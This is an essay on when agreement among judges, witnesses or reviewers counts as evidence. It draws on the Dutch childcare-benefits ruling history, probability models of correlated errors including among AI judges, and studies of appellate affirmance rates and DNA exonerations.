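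Rotterdam's judges also wrote the Division a letter explaining their objections. Judges from both levels discussed it at an informal meeting in February 2014. The Division's judges then discussed it among themselves and kept the rule. They never answered the letter, and their rulings did not address Rotterdam's arguments. The Division now regards this as a missed opportunity. From 2015 through 2018 it issued 727 more childcare rulings, though not all of them depended on the all-or-nothing rule.

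The Division's president, Van Ettekoven, gives a different impression of the lower courts in *Tussen wet en recht* (2021). One of his seven reasons for the late change of course is that the Division met little resistance from the district courts and legal scholars. He presents this as a fact, not a reproach, and a footnote exempts the Rotterdam court, whose courage he praises. He says he doesn't know why the other ten district courts did not follow Rotterdam, but suggests they may have seen no point in contradicting settled case law.

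The president's remark is compatible with the Venice Commission's finding, but it is a poor excuse for the delay. After the Division overruled the court that objected, it could expect few objections from the other courts, whatever their judges thought. When ten courts follow the Division because it would otherwise reverse them, their rulings are no evidence that the Division is right.

Some of the early agreement was genuine. The district courts reported in their own review, quoted by Raad van State, that most of their judges had found the cases of 2010 to 2013 clear. The parents in those cases often had neither proof of payment nor the required written contract. The judges may well have reached their view without prompting from the Division. But their agreement about parents who could prove nothing does not support applying the rule to parents who could prove most of their costs.

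The scholars' silence is also hard to interpret. A study that Van Ettekoven cites found that only two authors had written about the all-or-nothing case law before October 2019. After the Division changed its position, many more did, and most thought the old reading was wrong. They may have been right, but the Division's change may have influenced their criticism.

### Whether the statute left a choice

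The best defense of the Division is that parliament wrote a harsh law and the judges had to apply it. Under Article 26 of the general law on income-related benefits, a person who received too much had to repay "the entire amount of the recovery". The Dutch constitution bars courts from striking down acts of parliament as unconstitutional. Dutch administrative law has a general principle of proportionality, but under the prevailing doctrine it gives way to a specific statute that leaves no discretion.

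This defense combines two questions: how much allowance the parents were entitled to, and how much of any overpayment they had to return. By its wording, Article 26 covers only the second. If the parents in the example were entitled to €7,921 for 2015, the overpayment was €8,016, and they had to repay all of that. They owed €15,937 only if partial proof gave them no entitlement at all. The Childcare Act governed entitlement but did not settle whether partial proof did so, as Raad van State acknowledges. Van Ettekoven also concedes that the Division could have read the Childcare Act differently in 2011, though he thinks it could not have read Article 26 differently.

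On 23 October 2019 the Division abandoned the rule in two rulings. In one, it held that the tax authority must consider proportionality when deciding how much allowance parents are entitled to, even if they can prove only part of their costs. In the other, it applied the same principle to decisions about reclaiming money. The judges did this by reinterpreting existing statutes. Parliament added a broader hardship clause only in 2020, in response to the rulings.

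Under Jackson's argument about reversals, a change of mind alone doesn't show that the earlier decision was wrong. Judges can also stretch a statute to reach a result they want. Van Ettekoven calls the 2019 solution an emergency measure and admits that the new reading of Article 26 doesn't fit its text well, but he considers the new reading of the Childcare Act compatible with that law. The Rotterdam court's rulings are better evidence that the judges had a choice, because that court had found room for a proportionate result about six years earlier. The Venice Commission adds that the Division had already weighed proportionality in other disputes over income-related benefits, where it applied the European Convention on Human Rights.

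The defense therefore fails for the Childcare Act, and the reading of that act turned a debt of €8,016 into one of €15,937. The defense partly holds for Article 26, where the question is whether judges could let parents repay less than they had been overpaid, for example because of hardship.

It is harder to say when the Division went wrong. In 2011 the strict reading gave an acceptable result for the parents in those cases, but the judges mistakenly worded it to cover all other parents too. By February 2014 they had seen parents with partial proof and had heard the Rotterdam court's argument for treating them differently. After that, they could not blame their delay in changing the reading on a lack of alternatives.

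### Why the change took until 2019

The Division found no single explanation for the delay. According to Raad van State, its judges and staff lawyers debated the rule intensively in 2014 and 2016, but felt unable to apply proportionality because their own earlier interpretation of the law left no room for it. Some of those involved recalled that colleagues heavily emphasized consistent case law, and that it was difficult to raise concerns about the outcome for particular parents.

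The judges also misunderstood what happened after their rulings. At hearings, the tax authority's representatives told them that parents could get a payment plan suited to their means, and that after 24 monthly installments the authority would not collect the rest. But the authority ignored some debts when it calculated what parents could afford, so some parents with a plan still faced forced collection. The Division rarely saw this because disputes over collection went to the civil courts.

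The payment plans that had reassured the judges also excluded parents whom the authority considered guilty of intent or gross negligence. Figures cited by the Venice Commission suggest that the authority applied these labels to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019, and that 94 percent of the labels were unjustified. Many people who needed a payment plan therefore could not get one.

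Settlements further concealed the problem. From 2015 the Division's judges helped parents and the tax authority settle about 100 cases, roughly a tenth of those about allowances cut to zero. These parents got a better result, but the Division kept no record of the settlements and did not tell the district courts about them, so district judges continued to see the strict published rulings without knowing about the milder outcomes. Lawyers who took part in the review said that a large number of settlements can be a sign that the law, or the way courts apply it, is too strict.

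Warnings from outside had little immediate effect. In 2017 the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, criticized the treatment of 232 families whose allowance the tax authority had abruptly stopped. The Division had ruled in favor of parents in this group after they lost in the district courts, so its judges probably did not think the criticism was aimed at them. But those rulings concerned the sudden stop in payments and left the all-or-nothing rule in place.

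These explanations come mostly from the people who made the rulings. An independent committee supervised the review, but the Division carried it out, and the committee wrote that it could not clearly tell from the interview records whether the court's culture had contributed to the delay.

### Failures in all three branches

Van Ettekoven writes that the Division became convinced it had to act after government and parliament had failed for years to intervene. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the legislature, the tax authority and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. In 2024 the report of another parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), again found fault with all three branches.

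The Venice Commission also found serious and systemic failings in every branch of government. Parliament had passed the law without a workable hardship clause, the tax authority had enforced it rigidly, and the courts had not intervened decisively. The commission concluded that the country's safeguards eventually worked, but took much longer than they should have. It proposed hardship or proportionality clauses in future laws where appropriate, simpler complaint procedures, and a way for judges to alert the other branches when a law causes systematic problems.

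Public alarm over benefit fraud was a common cause of the failures in all three branches, which are supposed to check one another. In 2013 it came to light that a criminal scheme had brought people to the Netherlands to claim benefits, and politicians demanded tougher enforcement. The following year, parliament rejected a motion to investigate how harshly the tax authority was reclaiming money. Members of the Division said in internal discussions that the political debate about benefit abuse had influenced their judgment too.

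### The apology and the new safeguards

In November 2021 the Division concluded that it could and should have abandoned the rule earlier. It apologized for failing to give parents the legal protection they were entitled to expect.

It also announced measures to encourage disagreement among its judges. In cases that might change the law, they would write out alternative rulings and could assign a colleague to argue the other side. Rulings would more often give the arguments for and against the outcome. The Division also planned to discuss a "stop button" that would let a judge or staff lawyer pause a case to reconsider a rule that seemed unjust. To bring in outside views, it appointed two more advocates general, who write independent legal opinions for the court, and began to invite comments from people who are not parties to a case. It also sought closer contact with the Ombudsman and the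 district courts.

A colleague who argued the other side might have considered Rotterdam's reasoning more carefully, but would have known no more than the other judges about how the tax authority collected its debts. The Ombudsman or an outside expert could have supplied that information. But information alone would not have been enough, since the judges already had Rotterdam's arguments and did not answer them.

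Raad van State's *Verslag van de werkgroep rechterlijke oordeelsvorming* (2021), by a working group of the Division's own judges and lawyers, warns against being too quick to adopt rules that allow few exceptions, and recommends that the Division periodically review its existing ones. The Division's main report says that it has too many lines of case law to review them all periodically, and instead promises a review when there are concrete warning signs. This is a weaker safeguard, because lower courts are an important source of such warnings but have little reason to keep objecting to a rule once the Division has overruled them.

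The Division did not reopen closed appeals on its own initiative, but it considered requests for revision, one of several ways to reopen a final decision. In the 2019 rulings it also pointed out that parents who had lost under the old rule could ask the tax authority to recalculate their allowance. Both routes required parents to come forward again, and many of them had gone through the original appeals without a lawyer.

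## When agreement is evidence of correctness

Once the Division had overruled the Rotterdam court, the other Dutch district courts' agreement was almost no evidence for the all-or-nothing rule, because they would probably have agreed even if the rule was wrong.

More generally, agreement supports a verdict to the extent that it would be less likely if the verdict were wrong. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number. It is the chance of the agreement if the verdict is right, divided by the chance of the same agreement if the verdict is wrong. Multiplying the earlier odds that the verdict is right by this ratio gives the new odds:

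odds after = odds before × P(agreement | right) / P(agreement | wrong)

If the ratio is 1, the agreement changes nothing, however many people agree.

What people agree on also affects the ratio. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), on proof in court, describes an eyewitness whose story would clear the defendant but is so unusual that it sounds invented. If a second, independent witness tells a similar story, both become more believable, because two liars are unlikely to make up the same odd story separately. Similarly, two reviewers who separately report that a trial had 421 patients, not 412, are more convincing than two who only approve the report. Reviewers can easily approve the same report by mistake, because there is only one way to approve it but many possible objections.

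### Three approvals of one report

Suppose one in five of the company's draft reports contains a false claim, reviewers always approve sound reports, and each reviewer misses 10 percent of the false ones. Out of 10,000 drafts, all 8,000 sound ones would get three approvals. If the reviewers' misses are independent, 2 of the 2,000 false ones would too, so a draft with three approvals has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being false. With the common cause from the earlier example, 5.0 percent of the false reports, or about 100 drafts, get past all three reviewers, and the chance rises to about 1 in 81.

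The table shows the chance that a report is false after every reviewer has approved it.

| Approvals | Independent misses | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 41 | 1 in 41 |
| 2 | 1 in 401 | 1 in 77 |
| 3 | 1 in 4,001 | 1 in 81 |
| 5 | 1 in 400,001 | 1 in 81 |

When the reviewers' errors share the common cause, the first approval is very informative, the second helps somewhat, and the rest hardly matter. A company that wrongly assumed the errors were independent would underestimate the risk after three approvals by a factor of about 50.

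Many standard methods for combining AI judges' votes assume that the judges' errors are independent. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three judges in which such a method picks the wrong answer with near certainty, even though it uses the correct error rate for each judge. The paper also proves that the problem can persist with any number of judges, each better than chance. In its example, the judges sometimes all choose the wrong answer together, and the method treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence. With enough judges, a method that used the true pattern of dependence would make almost no errors, but someone would first have to discover that pattern.

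Trust in one verdict is different from trust in the system that produced it. With the common cause, 98.8 percent of the reports that three reviewers approve are sound. A company with no reviewers would reach 99 percent if its writer made a false claim in only 1 report in 100. But the three reviewers stop 95 percent of false reports, which matters if the writer gets worse. If half the drafts were false, about 1 in 21 of the reports the three reviewers approved would be false, compared with 1 in 2 without review.

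### When unanimity lowers confidence

A common cause can make further approvals useless. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that further agreement can also reduce confidence. One of its examples is a police line-up, where witnesses try to identify the person who committed a crime.

Gunn and colleagues take their error rates from an experiment in which people watched a staged crime. When the culprit was in the line-up, 52 percent of witnesses picked the right person. When the culprit was absent, 80 percent still picked somebody. They assume that these witnesses chose at random among six people, which gives an innocent suspect about a 13 percent chance of being picked.

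They then suppose that 1 percent of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect is the only person who fits the description. In a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90 percent of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent at the start, one identification raises the probability of guilt to 79 percent, and three raise it to 94 percent. With more unanimous witnesses the probability falls, to 59 percent with ten and 52 percent with thirteen.

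The probability of guilt falls because witnesses are unreliable even when the suspect is guilty. Thirteen witnesses would all pick a guilty suspect from a fair line-up only about once in 4,900 tries, but they would all pick the suspect from a biased line-up about once in four. Biased line-ups are rare, but after thirteen unanimous identifications there is a 96 percent chance that the line-up was biased, in which case the identifications are not evidence of guilt. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, Gunn and colleagues find that ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence than three.

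Gunn and colleagues use the same reasoning to defend a rule of ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges and needed at least 13 guilty votes to condemn a defendant, but if all 23 voted guilty, the defendant went free. The reason given in the Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic law, is that a sentence had to wait until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defense. They take a unanimous guilty vote as a sign that the court had missed something.

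For this example, Gunn and colleagues borrow estimated error rates from modern juries and assume that judges in a biased trial vote guilty 95 percent of the time. If 1 percent of trials are biased, the probability of guilt is about 99 percent when 20 of the 23 judges vote to convict, 79 percent when 22 do, and 59 percent when all 23 do. The ancient rule therefore blocks the least reliable convictions, but it still allows those by 22 votes to 1, which are not much more reliable. A court determined to convict could also have evaded the rule by asking one judge to dissent. They caution that the exact figures are unlikely to be right, partly because judges discuss their cases and so don't vote independently.

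### What the unanimity result assumes

Confidence falls in the line-up because honest witnesses often fail to recognize a guilty suspect, which makes genuine unanimity rare. In the drug example, sound reports always pass, so confidence levels off instead of falling. It also levels off in Gunn and colleagues' cryptography example, where a computer tests whether a number is prime by repeating a check that every prime passes and any other number fails at least three times out of four. After 64 rounds, the chance of accepting a non-prime should be at most 2⁻¹²⁸. But Gunn and colleagues estimate a chance of about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ that a memory error within a month makes the program accept every number. After about 21 rounds, this risk is larger than the risk that a non-prime passes every check. More rounds won't reduce it, so the remedy is error-correcting memory.

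Reviewers sometimes object to sound work, so an AI review stack can behave like the line-up. Suppose a software fault makes every reviewer approve the same 1 report in 100 without reading it. On the rest, each reviewer independently passes 90 percent of sound reports and misses 10 percent of false ones. If one report in five is false and three reviewers all approve a report, the chance that it is false is about 1 in 267. That chance rises to 1 in 143 with ten unanimous reviewers and 1 in 53 with twenty. A company that sees twenty reviewers approve the same report should check whether they read it.

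The line-up result also assumes that the fault affects every witness and makes their answers unrelated to the truth. If witnesses viewing a biased line-up were still slightly more likely to pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one, then as more of them agreed, the probability of guilt would fall at first and then rise again.

### Whether dependent opinions count

Philosophers disagree about whether an opinion that depends on another can add any support. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who has to choose between two experts who contradict each other. Counting how many other experts take each side may not help, because one of the two may be a guru with many followers who believe whatever the guru believes. They would accept a false claim from the guru as readily as a true one, so their number is irrelevant.

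Goldman demonstrates this with the likelihood ratio. If two people, X and Y, both believe a claim, the ratio for their combined agreement is a product of two parts:

[P(X believes it | true) / P(X believes it | false)] × [P(Y believes it | X does, true) / P(Y believes it | X does, false)]

If Y is a blind follower, both probabilities in the second part are 1, so Y's opinion has no effect. It also has no effect if Y follows X only 80 percent of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement adds support only if Y would be less likely to accept the claim when X is mistaken. This could be because Y has separate evidence, or has listened to X's reasons and looked hard for objections. An arbiter that reads the reviewers' comments can therefore still add support if it would reject bad arguments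 more often than good ones.

Jennifer Lackey objected in 2013 that there is no good way to define the kind of dependence that makes an opinion worthless. Barnett explains her argument in *Belief Dependence* using the example of a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, Beth gives another, and Chad copies Beth. Chad's agreement is worth something if he first checked Beth's answer, or at least whether she is good at logic. It is worth nothing if he copied blindly, but Lackey thinks this is because blind copying is irrational, so Chad is not Beth's equal as a source. On this view, we don't need a principle that discounts dependent opinions.

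Barnett replies with a case in which everybody is rational and nobody copies anyone else. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex from the way it struts, a method that is right 90 percent of the time and that nobody misapplies. Dawn judges from head movements, which is also right 90 percent of the time. If the millions think a chicken is male and Dawn thinks it is female, the chicken is equally likely to be either. The millions count as one opinion because they were all bound to reach the same answer. Barnett's example is convincing, and it applies to AI review if a company runs many copies of one model on the same documents.

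Suppose Beth and Chad are each right five times out of six. Beth's answer alone is 83 percent likely to be right, and Chad's agreement doesn't change that if he copies her blindly. If he works independently and agrees, the probability rises to 96 percent. If he copies Beth but catches half of her mistakes and never changes a correct answer, his agreement raises it to 91 percent. Agreement is even stronger evidence than in the independent case if their weaknesses differ so much that they never make the same mistake, because any answer they share is then certain to be right.

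Under Barnett's test, one opinion depends completely on another if an observer who knew the second could have predicted the first with certainty. But an opinion can fail this test and still add no evidence. In Barnett's example, Chad rolls a die, copies Beth's answer unless the die shows a six, and otherwise gives the opposite answer. He agrees with Beth five times out of six whether or not she is right, so the second part of Goldman's ratio is 1 and his agreement is worthless as evidence. An AI reviewer can look independent in the same way if its verdicts differ from another model's only because of random variation between runs.

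In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees with Goldman that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general and that its proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Lackey disagrees with Goldman less than Coady does. Lackey's careful copier would sometimes refuse to copy a mistake, so that person's agreement adds support by Goldman's test too. Lackey and Goldman differ mainly over why blind agreement is worthless, and Barnett's chicken example favors Goldman's explanation.

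### The votes of other judges

Posner and Vermeule (2016), in *The Votes of Other Judges*, similarly ask whether judges who decide a case together should rely only on the legal sources and the lawyers' arguments or also treat each other's votes as evidence. Suppose a judge finds a criminal statute perfectly clear, but three able colleagues read it the opposite way. Their votes are a reason to suspect that the statute is ambiguous, which could change the result because courts may resolve ambiguity in the defendant's favor.

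The Volokh Conspiracy's *Does judicial disagreement imply ambiguity?* suggests that judges should treat each other's votes as evidence only if they share the relevant parts of an approach to interpretation. A judge who relies strictly on a statute's words may learn little from a colleague who asks what the legislature wanted to achieve. This limit is reasonable for dissenting votes. But judges who share an approach are also more likely to share its mistakes, so agreement between judges with different approaches is better evidence that a result is right.

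A judge who considers colleagues' votes can be right more often, but the court's vote then becomes weaker evidence that its decision is correct. Suppose three judges each have a 70 percent chance of being right, with independent errors. If the first two agree and the third disagrees, the first two are 70 percent likely to be right, so the third would do better to join them. But if the third always joins, a 3–0 vote shows only that the first two agreed, and it is right about 84 percent of the time. A lawyer who assumed the three votes were independent would estimate 93 percent. The third judge's switch doesn't affect who wins, because two votes already decide the case. The court could preserve the judges' independent views by recording them before the judges confer.

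### Tests for shared blind spots

To use the likelihood ratio, a company or court needs to know how often its reviewers agree when they are wrong. It can't learn this by counting agreements, because reviewers agree most of the time whether they are accurate or share a blind spot.

The company can find out by planting known false claims in sound reports and counting how many get past every reviewer. Out of 100 planted errors, about 5 would get past all three reviewers in the example with the common cause, but most likely none would if their misses were independent. The staged-crime experiment worked similarly, because the researchers knew that some line-ups did not include the culprit. People can only plant errors they can think of, so the test will miss any blind spot that the person planting them shares with the reviewers. On a question without a settled answer, the company can still plant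 a contradiction or leave out an important source, but it cannot plant a wrong conclusion.

Later events can also show whether a verdict was right. Goldman's example is a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Only an expert can assess it now, but anyone in the city will be able to check it on the day. The company could follow up 300 unanimously approved reports once larger drug trials have settled their claims. If 1 in 81 is false, the company has about a 98 percent chance of finding at least one false report. If only 1 in 4,000 is false, the chance is about 7 percent. But outcomes can take years, and some never appear. A court that jails a defendant before trial doesn't learn whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Later events also can't settle questions of values, such as how much risk to the public justifies jailing someone.

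The company can get results sooner by sending some decisions to a reviewer who doesn't know the original verdicts and who uses different sources or methods, ideally ones that are strong where the first reviewers are weak. The sample should include both approved and rejected reports, so that a report's inclusion doesn't reveal its verdict. A disagreement identifies a case that needs a closer look, but it doesn't show who was right, and the new reviewer may also miss an error that is hard for everyone to catch. If the question has no settled answer, a disagreement may reflect only the difference in outlook that Jackson described.

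Once the company knows which reports were false, it can measure agreement on those alone. Suppose two reviewers check 1,000 reports, of which 200 are false, and each misses 20 of the false ones. They would agree on about 96 percent of all reports if their errors were independent and about 98 percent with the common cause. These figures are so close that someone could easily overlook the problem. But of the 20 false reports that the first reviewer missed, the second would miss about 2 if their errors were independent and 10 or 11 with the common cause. Twenty cases give only a rough estimate, though, and finding them requires another test, because nobody can tell which verdicts to count without knowing which reports were false.

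Disputed moral and legal questions are therefore the hardest to test. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath's point that experts are easiest to identify when there is an independent and largely uncontroversial way to check their answers, and that morality has none. But many disputed decisions also rest on checkable facts. Before *Kennedy v. Louisiana*, for example, a court could have tested whether its reviewers would notice a missing statute by giving them briefs with one deliberately removed, although no planted error could have shown whether the Constitution permits the death penalty for child rape.

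## What high affirmance rates on appeal show

Nobody plants errors in real appeals to test whether judges notice them, so people studying how well appeals work usually start with how often courts affirm. *Why Appeals Courts Rarely Reverse Lower Courts* (Barry Edwards, 2019) reviews data showing that American appeals courts affirm roughly 90 percent of the time. In criminal cases, they typically reverse 7 to 12 percent of convictions, according to Poliscidata's *Do Appellate Courts Actually Correct Errors?* (2025), a post on Edwards's blog.

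The U.S. Supreme Court reverses most of the decisions it reviews. It reversed 47 and affirmed 16 in the term that began in October 2024, and its average reversal rate since 2007 is 71.4 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates*.

It is tempting to conclude that trial judges are right 90 percent of the time and that appeals courts are wrong 70 percent of the time. Neither conclusion follows. Imagine three appeals courts that each hear 1,000 appeals and reverse 100 of them:

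| Imaginary court | Wrong decisions appealed | Wrong decisions reversed | Sound decisions reversed | Wrong decisions left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Inattentive | 400 | 100 | 0 | 300 |
| Arbitrary | 200 | 20 | 80 | 180 |

All three courts affirm 90 percent of the decisions they review. The arbitrary court reverses a tenth of the wrong decisions and a tenth of the sound ones, so its rulings don't depend on whether the decision was sound. Someone who knows only the affirmance rate can't tell these courts apart.

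### How the counting changes the rate

The rate also depends on which decisions people count. In the year to September 2025, the First Circuit, which covers part of New England, decided 572 appeals on the merits and affirmed in 428 of them, or 75 percent, according to U.S. Courts. Its official reversal rate was 14.4 percent, not 25 percent, because some appeals ended in other ways, such as dismissal.

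Publication makes a bigger difference. Federal appeals courts left 85.9 percent of that year's decisions unpublished, U.S. Courts reports, and judges are more likely to publish an opinion when they reverse. Cohen and Dehejia found a reversal rate of 37 percent among published decisions. If courts reverse 37 percent of published decisions and 10 percent of all decisions, they reverse only about 6 percent of unpublished ones. A lawyer who reads only published opinions will therefore greatly overestimate how often appeals succeed.

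### Rival explanations

There are at least six possible reasons for a high affirmance rate, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Few errors below | An independent check of affirmed decisions finds few mistakes |
| Selection of cases | The rate changes with who can appeal and what it costs them |
| Deference | Courts reverse findings of fact less often than rulings on law |
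| Bias toward the existing result | Swapping the winner below changes who wins on appeal |
| Reluctance to reverse colleagues | Reviewers affirm more often when they work with the judge under review |
| Shared blind spots | Reviewers affirm certain kinds of wrong decision as readily as sound ones |

*The Futility of Appeal* draws on economics, political science and psychology to explain high affirmance rates. Selection theory, from economics, concerns which cases people choose to appeal. According to attitudinal theory, judges vote for the policies they prefer, so the affirmance rate should depend on whether the panel and the trial judge have similar politics. New institutionalists add that judges respond to the rules and customs of their court, including deference.

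The psychological explanations for high affirmance rates are status quo bias, which is a preference for leaving things as they are, and omission bias, which is the tendency to think harm from acting is worse than equal harm from doing nothing. A judge who wrongly affirms can feel that the trial court made the mistake, whereas wrongly reversing creates a new one.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Deference and selection could account for most affirmances even if bias or a shared blind spot accounts for the worst ones.

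### Which cases reach the court

The obvious explanation for the Supreme Court's high reversal rate is that it chooses most of its cases. It decided only 68 argued cases in each of its 2023 and 2024 terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Courts of Appeals* (2026), while the federal appeals courts decide more than 24,000 appeals a year. The justices have little reason to take a case just to approve an ordinary ruling. The Texas Supreme Court also chooses most of its cases, and it reversed in 72.3 percent of those it heard and decided in its 2024–2025 term, according to The Texas Lawbook.

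The Fourth Circuit, which ruled against Phyllis Anderson, is an extreme example. In the term that ended in 2025, the Supreme Court reversed every Fourth Circuit ruling it reviewed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fourth Circuit Loses at Supreme Court With Every Ruling Reversed* (2025). But the justices reviewed only a handful of its rulings, and it decided about 2,500 appeals on the merits in a year, so the reversals don't mean it is always wrong.

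Appeals courts can't choose their cases in this way, but litigants can choose whether to settle or appeal. In the simplest version of selection theory, parties settle when the likely result is clear, so only close cases remain and appellants win about half of them. A 90 percent affirmance rate is far above the roughly 50 percent this predicts. One likely reason is that many people have little to lose by appealing. A prisoner with a 60-year sentence may reasonably file an appeal that has a 5 percent chance of success. Many such appeals would produce a high affirmance rate even if judges reviewed each one perfectly.

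The same selection limits what the rate can reveal about trial courts, because it leaves out every decision that nobody appealed.

### Reviewers who affirm more often than others

Whether a decision is affirmed depends on who reviews it as well as on its quality. In the March 2026 revision of their paper, Cohen and Dehejia estimate that since 2000, panels of three Republican nominees have reversed about 39 percent of published decisions by Republican-nominated trial judges, while panels of three Democratic nominees have reversed about 48 percent. Courts assign panels more or less at random, so both kinds of panel should receive decisions of about the same quality. The 9-percentage-point gap must therefore come mainly from the reviewers.

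In the 2025 version, Cohen and Dehejia put that gap at more than 13 points. They also changed their explanation for why panels favor trial judges from their own party, an effect they estimated at only 1.3 to 1.6 points. They now find the effect strongest in ideological cases and attribute it more to a shared legal philosophy than to party loyalty.

Personal relationships may matter more. The economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal and Clare Leaver studied England's higher courts, where reviewers may soon work alongside the judge whose ruling they are reviewing. The timing of this work was effectively random, so it was unrelated to the quality of the ruling. Reviewers who knew they would soon sit with the judge affirmed 30 percentage points more often than those who had no such prospect. The effect was stronger when the two held the same rank.

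A gap of 30 points is too large to dismiss, but it comes from a small group of judges who meet often. American trial judges sometimes sit on appeals panels as visitors, so the same awkwardness could arise, though most of them rarely work with the judges who review them. The English result also doesn't show how many of the extra affirmances were mistakes, since some of those rulings would have deserved to stand anyway.

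Workload may also influence affirmance rates. Federal appeals courts decided 24,318 appeals on the merits in the year to September 2025, 76.2 percent of them without oral argument, according to U.S. Courts. With three judges on each panel and roughly 180 active judges, that comes to about 400 votes per judge, although senior and visiting judges cast some of them.

*Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) studied the Second and Ninth Circuits after 2001, when a surge of immigration appeals reached them. The two courts began to reverse fewer civil decisions, according to the summary in *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?* (Howell, 2026). The surge gave trial judges no reason to get better at civil cases, so the busy appeals judges were probably reviewing those decisions less closely.

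Howell suggests that overworked judges may use the affirmance rate as a shortcut, since always guessing that the court will affirm correctly predicts most appeals. If they do, a high rate helps keep itself high. Howell tested this with more than 700,000 opinions from 24 state appeals courts, reasoning that courts with more judges should reverse more often. Each added judge was associated with a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the reversal rate, but the plausible range was from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 1.3. The test was too weak to settle the question because only four of the courts had ever gained four or more judges at once.

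### An experiment that changed who had won

Barry Edwards argues that court records can't show whether appeals judges favor the existing result, because the side that won in the lower court usually had the better case. So he ran an experiment in which law students and political science majors decided appeals, and he randomly varied which side had won.

Suppose 60 percent of readers think the plaintiff should win, whatever the lower court did. Then 60 percent will affirm if the plaintiff won below, and 40 percent will affirm if the defendant won. The average affirmance rate across the two versions of the case is 50 percent, however strong or weak the plaintiff's case is. If equal numbers of readers see each version, an average above 50 percent therefore shows that the lower court's result makes readers more likely to favor that result.

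Edwards found a significant bias toward affirming, which he estimates may raise the affirmance rate of real courts by as much as 7 percent. Without this "affirmation bias," a rate of 90 percent would fall to 83 percent if he means percentage points, or to 84 percent if he means a relative increase. The bias explains little of why most appeals fail, but it would matter a great deal to people with good appeals. If courts would reverse 16 or 17 percent of decisions without the bias and actually reverse 10 percent, then roughly four in ten of the appeals that should have succeeded fail because of it.

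That estimate is an upper limit, and it comes from students. The lower court's ruling may influence judges less, because they have more practice at setting a result aside and answer publicly for their rulings. It could also influence them more, because they have hundreds of other appeals to decide and colleagues they could offend. This influence isn't always a bias, since appeals judges are required to give some deference to findings of fact. It is harder to defend on pure questions of law, which they are supposed to decide for themselves.

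Edwards calls for further research. His design can show that reviewers lean toward the existing result, but not how often that result is wrong.

### Innocent people who appealed

Measuring whether appeals catch errors requires knowing which decisions were wrong. *Judging Innocence* (Garrett, 2008) examined the first 200 people in the United States whom DNA tests cleared after conviction. The first was exonerated in 1989 and the 200th in April 2007. Almost all of them were convicted of rape, murder or both. Eyewitnesses had testified against 79 percent of them, and 16 percent had falsely confessed.

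Courts had issued written decisions with reasons in 133 of these cases. Garrett couldn't tell what the courts had decided in the other 67, or why, so he left them out of the analysis of appeals. He counted a reversal only if a court threw out the conviction or ordered a new trial before the DNA exoneration, and no higher court undid that ruling. He included later challenges as well as the first appeal.

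Courts reversed the convictions of 18 of the 133 people, or 14 percent. Seven of those 18 were among the 12 people sentenced to death. Garrett set the death penalty cases aside because courts reverse unusually often in them. Among the other 121 people, courts reversed 11 convictions, or 9 percent.

Garrett couldn't fairly compare this with the reversal rate for criminal cases in general, nominally 1 to 2 percent, because most people convicted of a crime plead guilty and nearly all the exonerees had gone to trial. So for each of the 121, he searched a legal database for a conviction for the same crime, in the same state, with a reported decision in the same year. He took the first case that fit and checked only afterward whether a court had reversed it, so the outcome couldn't affect his choice.

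A Chicago court sentenced Ronnie Bullock, one of the exonerees, to 60 years for the rape and kidnapping of a nine-year-old girl. The girl and another young victim had picked him out of a lineup. The appeals court rejected his complaint that the identification procedure was suggestive. DNA tests cleared him after he had spent eleven and a half years in prison.

Garrett matched Bullock with Daniel Holland, who was also serving 60 years in Illinois for rape and kidnapping. Holland had confessed after a violent encounter with the police that left him with two broken ribs. A state appeals court reversed his conviction, but the Illinois Supreme Court reinstated it. A federal judge later ruled for him too, but a higher court again overturned the ruling. Holland asked for a DNA test in 1996, and a judge refused. He apparently died in prison in 2005.

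In the matched group, courts reversed 12 of 121 convictions, or 10 percent. The innocent did no better than people convicted of similar crimes.

### What an affirmance said about innocence

An affirmance is evidence of guilt only if courts affirm wrongful convictions less often than correct ones. Here, courts left standing 91 percent of the innocent people's convictions and 90 percent of the matched ones. The likelihood ratio for innocence is therefore 0.91/0.90, or about 1.01. If a prisoner has a 5 percent chance of being innocent before the appeal, the chance after an affirmance is 5.05 percent. A judge, journalist or parole board that treats a failed appeal as confirmation of guilt is relying on almost no evidence.

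Some people in the matched group may be innocent too. Nobody knows whether Holland was guilty, for example. Garrett tried to build a group of people whose guilt DNA tests had confirmed, but found only 63. Of those, 36 had written decisions, and 15 of the 36 were death penalty cases. But innocent people in the matched group can't easily explain the result. Even if half of that group were innocent and won reversals at the same rate as the exonerees, courts would have reversed the convictions of only about 11 percent of the guilty half, and the ratio would still be close to 1.

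A more serious problem is that the innocent group leaves out people who were acquitted at retrial after an appeals court reversed their convictions, because they never needed a DNA test. Garrett acknowledges this and calls his work a study of known failures. Suppose 1,000 innocent people appeal and courts reverse 200 of the convictions. Retrials free 120 of these people and convict the other 80 again. If DNA tests later clear the 880 who are still convicted, a researcher who studies them will find reversals in 80 cases, or about 9 percent, although the true rate was 20 percent.

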